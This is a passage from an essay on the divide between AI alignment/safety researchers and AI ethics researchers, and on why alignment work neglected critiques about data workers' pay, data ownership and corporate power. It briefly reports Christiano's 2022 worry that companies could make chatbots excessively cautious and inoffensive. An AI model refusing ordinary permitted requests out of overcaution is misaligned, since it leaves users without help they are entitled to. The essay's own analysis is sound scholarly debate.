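A safety researcher's blog post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, suggests that ethics researchers were more hostile to safety researchers than the reverse. It jokes that a future historian will discover that ethics researchers mistook safety researchers for accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and that accelerationists mistook them for ethicists, while the safety researchers wanted to be friends with both. This account flatters the author's own community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mention less friendly views of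 AI ethics, such as that its members deny what AI can do or work on problems that do not matter to humanity's long-term future.

### Attempts at reconciliation

People began trying to bring the communities together well before 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe two proposals. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that dividing research into near-term and long-term concerns caused confusion and worsened conflict. A year later, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that scholars cooperate on particular policies both sides wanted, without first settling their deeper disagreements.

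Governments have sometimes managed this kind of cooperation by using the word "safety" loosely. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a boundary object, a concept that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights, disruption to workers, biological weapons and the monitoring of foreign developments. Such a document gives everyone something without requiring alignment researchers to study labour. Its provisions for workers also mainly concerned those whom AI might displace. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

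Researchers have founded an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but point out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggest joint conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also suggest tests that combine the two fields' standards, though these would still judge the model rather than the company. For instance, a model might have to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treat different groups fairly.

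The bridging papers typically use an alignment method to address an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. Around 31% deal with moral reasoning and 25% with reward models, compared with about 10% each among the disengaged papers. Only about one of the 59 bridging papers discusses labour exploitation at length. If the split had been the main obstacle to labour criticism, researchers who worked across it should have introduced that criticism into alignment research, but this evidence suggests that they mostly did not.

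Criticism of AI as colonial reached alignment research in at least one case. Kush Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote as an example of bridging the divide, argues that values should come from the communities that will use a model, not from a supposedly universal standard. It also warns that open access to a model can be colonial if people cannot afford it. These passages are about whose values a model follows and who can use it, whereas Couldry and Mejias object to the taking of data itself. Varshney brought the critics' vocabulary into alignment research but applied it to a question the field already recognised.

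Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh end with five subjects the fields could work on together: what tests of AI can prove, how different safeguards interfere with one another, who should control openly released models, how groups of AI systems behave, and how the public can oversee companies that are racing each other. Work on control of open models and on public oversight could lead to criticism of the companies' power. None of the five is about data workers, whom *The MisAnthropic Statement* also left out when it brought ethicists and safety researchers together.

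### Which came first

The communities may have separated because they already cared about different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips in 2003. The two main AI ethics conferences both started in 2018. Alignment researchers had chosen their central problem long before AI ethics had its own conferences, and before RLHF made their work depend on many raters. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop quoted, the linguist Emily Bender called talk of a "schism" between the two groups ahistorical, since for the most part they had never been united.

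A split that results from different priorities can still help keep criticism out later. Once each community has its own teachers, forums and conferences, newcomers learn one set of problems and may never consider the other. Dates can help distinguish this slow effect from that of the public quarrel in 2023. If the quarrel had driven social criticism out of safety research, the share of safety papers that mention harm to people should have fallen afterwards. Silva and Oduro found that it hardly changed between 2020 and 2025. However, the share was already low, so an earlier, less public separation could have kept it there.

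Companies published less about their data workers after 2023, but by then ChatGPT had turned their models into valuable products, which explains the change at least as well as a dispute among researchers does. Roytburg and Miller's figures don't show the order of events either, because they start in 2020 and combine all the years into a single network.

The fields may have since moved closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts from each year and found that the two fields' papers were becoming more alike, mainly because safety papers increasingly resembled ethics papers. They caution that researchers who write with the help of AI may all be starting to sound the same.

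Members of both communities were already working together at DeepMind before the public quarrel. Laura Weidinger led the 2021 taxonomy of language-model risks, and her co-authors included Kasirzadeh, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, and William Isaac, who also co-wrote *Decolonial AI*. An alignment researcher at one of the leading AI companies could therefore easily hear the labour criticism from a colleague.

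## Would the field have passed over the criticism anyway?

The rival explanation is that alignment researchers thought the three charges were for others to study, because of how they defined alignment and what their methods could measure. On this view, hearing the labour criticism from a colleague would have changed little, and the field would have left out all three charges even if universities had employed every researcher and governments had funded all the work.

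### Alignment as loyalty

Dai criticised Christiano's definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants but may not always succeed. The definition covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out what the right thing is. Christiano acknowledged that some other definitions were much broader.

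An assistant can be completely loyal to an employer who underpays the cleaners. Similarly, on this definition, raters' wages and writers' consent would matter to alignment only if H cared about them.

Researchers have disagreed about who H should be. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan from DeepMind, asked how to create agents that follow the user's intentions. By 2022, Christiano was writing about what an AI's designer wants. With ChatGPT, the designer is a company and the user is its customer, so the choice can matter a great deal. But data workers' own wishes don't count in either version, because the company pays them to judge answers on someone else's behalf.

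The field could have settled on a broader definition of alignment. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's was gaining support. Carroll compared methods by their training signal, their assumptions about the human, their output and how well they would scale. A survey organised this way can describe the human's part in training at length without mentioning that person's pay.

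Christiano has said that he adopted his usage of "alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion that included many people from MIRI. One participant suggested using the word for what Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem. Principal-agent problems arise when someone relies on another party whose goals may differ. Bostrom's first problem was between the sponsors of an AI project and the people they hire to build the AI, and he thought ordinary management could deal with it. The second was between those people and the AI itself. Criticism of AI companies is closer to the first, since it concerns whether anyone can hold the builders to account, so a word that referred only to the second would leave it out. Christiano joined OpenAI the same year, but the idea came from a discussion with people from MIRI, a nonprofit that did not sell chatbots.

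### Christiano's 2022 argument

In 2022, after leaving OpenAI, Christiano argued that people should not judge alignment by companies' decisions about their products. He feared that if companies used alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, frustrated users would turn against alignment itself. If researchers solved the technical problem, developers could decide whether their systems wrote sexual content or gave political opinions, customers could choose among the systems, and regulators could set limits. Christiano had personal views on such decisions but did not think promoting them was part of his job as an alignment researcher.

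A researcher could treat wages the same way, supporting the Kenyan workers in private and leaving them out of her papers. But Christiano made an exception for systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, saying he would try to build public agreement that developers must not deploy them. This demand concerns company conduct and does not follow from his definition of alignment, so the definition did not stop him from criticising companies. He chose which conduct to criticise by how much harm it might cause.

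Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, agreed that a backlash was possible but rejected the general idea that existential safety work is separate from work on nearer problems. Another reader set out an objection without fully endorsing it: if only a few large corporations could afford to build competitive AI, systems that reliably did what their designers wanted could give those corporations unprecedented power. People might then reasonably direct some of their concern at alignment research and ask why researchers did not work on AI that served humanity's overall values instead.

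Christiano doubted that anyone could invent a technique that served all of humanity but could not serve a smaller group. He expected only a few very large training projects, but thought competition would keep developers' profits reasonable and that a cartel would be illegal. The reader replied that developers might also gain cultural power, for example by giving all their systems the same ideology, without agreeing on prices.

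This exchange took place before Dai made a similar argument in 2023, so alignment researchers did not need outside critics to see the problem. But they could still treat it as separate from alignment. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, treats it as separate but serious. It argues that even if the countries with AI companies paid their own citizens a basic income, they might not share the wealth with other countries, and that markets could concentrate power before governments reacted.

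### A broader definition of safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would include all three charges. Many safety researchers would probably accept it if asked, but in practice they often treat work on data theft or the private concentration of power as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best to have, rather than which is correct, because the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts take part in political debate.

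They also suggest that safety evaluations might look for harm to workers who process data. This fits their definition only because the definition covers the development of AI as well as its use.

Governments have already received advice based on a definition this broad. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes "ghost work", the labour behind AI products, which consumers rarely know about. It warns that data workers may face graphic material, erratic schedules and heavy workloads, and that the industry's reliance on them can widen the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not.

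However, a broader definition of safety would not make wages part of alignment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat alignment as one topic within safety, so an alignment researcher could accept their whole argument and leave wages to other safety researchers. The broader definition might still help indirectly if both groups then attended the same conferences and advised the same governments.

### What the methods can measure

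The standard methods would make wages hard to study even for a researcher who wanted to include them, because raters' pay affects the result of training only if it changes their ratings. If a company that uses RLHF doubled its raters' pay and they made the same choices as before, the reward model would stay the same and training would produce the same chatbot.

Benchmarks have a similar limit because they score a model's answers, not its maker's conduct. But researchers can also score companies, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, and wages are easy to measure once a company discloses them.

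Some technical work has taken workers into account. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses published data on workers' preferences to study how to combine a benchmark's items into an overall score. It argues that a badly designed score directs companies' effort away from abilities that would improve people's welfare, and it says openly that its pro-worker stance is a position, not a fact. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) comes closer to the criticism about labour. It recommends research centred on data workers, because talking to them and learning from their errors and disagreements can improve both their conditions and the data. An alignment researcher could follow that advice without leaving her field, though she would have to study people as well as models.

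Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated why safety and ethics researchers so rarely do this in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work and 26 did sociotechnical work, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. The rest worked on governance or on philosophical and ethical questions.

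Participants rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. In the team's statistical model, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods that involved people 0.74 points higher on average than the others. Technical researchers also favoured them, but by 0.42 points.

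Practical obstacles mattered more than reluctance. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), participants rated lack of time 2.6 on average and lack of funding 2.3, but a preference for not doing such research only 1.3. One interviewee could not run a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper. Technical researchers were also less sure than sociotechnical researchers how to do such research, rating uncertainty about methods at 1.9 rather than 0.9.

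The survey included no questions about data workers' pay, and not all technical researchers work on alignment. People who attend a conference meant to unite safety and ethics may also be unusually open to other methods. But the results make the methodological explanation more plausible, because studying raters' working conditions would require the interviews and fieldwork that technical researchers are least prepared to do. Bo and colleagues point out that in RLHF the human is a training signal rather than the subject of the research.

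### Before the companies hired alignment researchers

If definitions and methods are the main cause, the neglect should have begun before alignment researchers worked at AI companies. MIRI and Bostrom wrote about the dangers of advanced AI long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and data workers and the ownership of data were not among their main concerns. This would show that employers did not start the neglect, but only if someone had already made the criticism by then.

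Critics had long made a version of the charge about power. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane et al., 2022) recounts the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 argument that computers had strengthened existing power from the beginning. His main example was the automation of American banking, which he had helped develop. In his view, computers offered technical solutions that let existing hierarchies survive without social change.

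Bostrom wrote about power in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered what a single AI project might do if it gained a decisive lead over everyone else, and argued that such technology should benefit all of humanity. His concern was who might control the future, whereas Weizenbaum had described the interests that computers already served. Later alignment research on coups and the loss of human control shares Bostrom's focus on the future. This focus began before most alignment researchers worked for companies, which supports the rival explanation.

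The history of the labour charge is less informative. People labelled data for AI well before RLHF, including for ImageNet, a large collection of images, but Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri did not publish *Ghost Work*, their book on such hidden labour, until 2019. Perrigo reported on the Kenyan workers in January 2023. Couldry and Mejias set out data colonialism earlier, in 2018, but OpenAI and DeepMind already employed alignment researchers by then.

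Early alignment theorists also had less reason to think about data workers, because they did not expect to need many. The discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a talk from MIRI, describes advanced AI as a powerful search algorithm that finds clever ways to satisfy our values while avoiding hazardous options. Nothing in that description requires thousands of people to compare answers. RLHF came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, so for almost all of the time that the field has relied on data workers, its leading researchers have had ties to AI companies. The early silence about labour therefore cannot show whether employment at AI companies mattered.

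### Machine learning as a whole

Alignment research may have inherited the habits of machine learning. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the main non-technical parts of 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, with half the papers ten years older than the rest. Of these papers, 98 did not mention possible negative impacts, one mentioned them and one discussed them. Performance was a selling point in 96 papers, while none mentioned justice or respect for persons.

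The team also found that the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Only two papers in the whole sample mentioned harm, so almost all of the older ones must have left it out too. Growing company involvement therefore cannot have caused most of the omission, although it may have helped it to last.

Researchers' training appears to matter too. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) examined about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that the main question was about society in 12% of them. The share was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists. "Society" included safety, healthcare and misinformation, so few of these papers may have criticised a company. The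 difference is what we would expect if scholars tend to study what their discipline taught them to, though social scientists may also join projects that already have a social question.

Even AI ethics researchers have narrowed their questions in this way. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 526 papers from the field's two main conferences between 2018 and 2021. Forty percent did not mention how AI systems affect any person or group, though the share fell from 61% in the first year to 29% in the last. Many papers used data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to make such predictions fairer. Few examined why police arrest some groups more often or whether better predictions would help the people in prison. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) cites a similar finding that quantitative work on fairness had displaced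 discussion of policy and governance at one of the conferences.

Alignment research is thus less unusual than its critics suggest. But its researchers have less excuse than most others in machine learning, who don't claim to be protecting people from AI. The comparison also doesn't explain why machine learning as a whole developed these habits, and companies and funders may be part of the reason.

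### Who keeps the definitions in place?

Definitions last because people teach them, fund work that fits them and reject work that does not. One student told Bo and colleagues about an adviser who wanted only to improve benchmark scores and build human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee, who wanted recognition as a theorist, avoided studies of people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Advisers and colleagues could discourage such work without an AI company's money, but a funder's call for proposals or a company's job advertisement could reinforce their preferences.

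Conferences can change what researchers discuss. NeurIPS began requiring statements about broader impacts in 2020. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023) cites a review of that year's statements in which labour was a recurring subject, along with bias, privacy and the environment. Researchers may have been writing about lost jobs rather than annotators' pay, but the rule prompted at least some of them to write about workers.

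Such rules can also become a formality. The current NeurIPS form lists disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions, and threats to privacy and security as examples of harm. These all come from using a system rather than making it, though a separate question covers crowd workers' pay. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) answers the question about impacts by stating that the work has no societal impact. Markus and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers often skipped impact statements or wrote very little.

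Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety researchers should treat the loss of jobs and bargaining power as a central risk. They accuse companies of taking copyrighted work, lobbying for favourable rules and concentrating wealth. They cite Couldry and Mejias on data colonialism, and a study in which job advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared. Their paper therefore brings much of the criticism into a debate about safety.

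One of their proposals also weakens the argument that ownership cannot be put into mathematical form. They recommend royalties based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Suppose a model earns $60 with Ana's book alone, $20 with Ben's alone, $100 with both and nothing with neither. Ana's book adds $60 if it comes first and $80 if it comes second, so her share is the average, $70. Ben's book adds $20 or $40, so his share is $30. The calculation shows how to divide the money, but not whether Ana agreed to the use of her book or how much of the income the company should keep.

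Even so, Hazra and colleagues write mostly about people AI might replace and artists whose work it uses. They do not examine the pay of the people who rate its answers. A broader definition of safety can therefore include labour without leading researchers to study the workers their own methods depend on.

### Disagreement with the critics

Some people in the field left the criticism aside because they did not fully accept it. Christiano, for example, answered the concern about power by predicting that competition would limit developers' profits. Someone who agrees with him has less reason to study market concentration, whoever employs them. His prediction may be wrong, but the disagreement over it is an ordinary economic one.

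The usual counterargument about labour is that data work may be better than the alternatives. When a Kenyan member of an effective altruism forum asked whether others worried about outsourcing such work to poorer countries, one person replied that people choose unpleasant jobs because these are the best available. The same person disliked the low pay, did not find this argument fully convincing, and thought the problem would be hard to solve by law. Critics can accept that a job is better than the alternatives and still object that a rich company could pay more.

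In another online discussion, someone writing for AI safety readers noted that the Kenyan workers earned more than what the writer took to be Nairobi's average wage. A reader objected that paying above the local market did not make the conditions acceptable, and pointed to the workers' trauma. The writer looked into the case again and revised the text to call it a serious issue. So at least one person in the community had played down the charge because of a weak comparison, and reconsidered when challenged.

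Companies also argue that training on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because the finished model does not reproduce the text word for word. A researcher who accepts this argument may see nothing to investigate, although a legal use can still seem unfair to the writers.

If most alignment researchers had considered the charges and rejected them, we would expect to find arguments against the charges in their papers. The clearest examples of such arguments come from forum discussions, where some participants were not researchers. Disagreement explains some individual choices, but not the choice of a researcher who never considered whether data workers' wages were fair.
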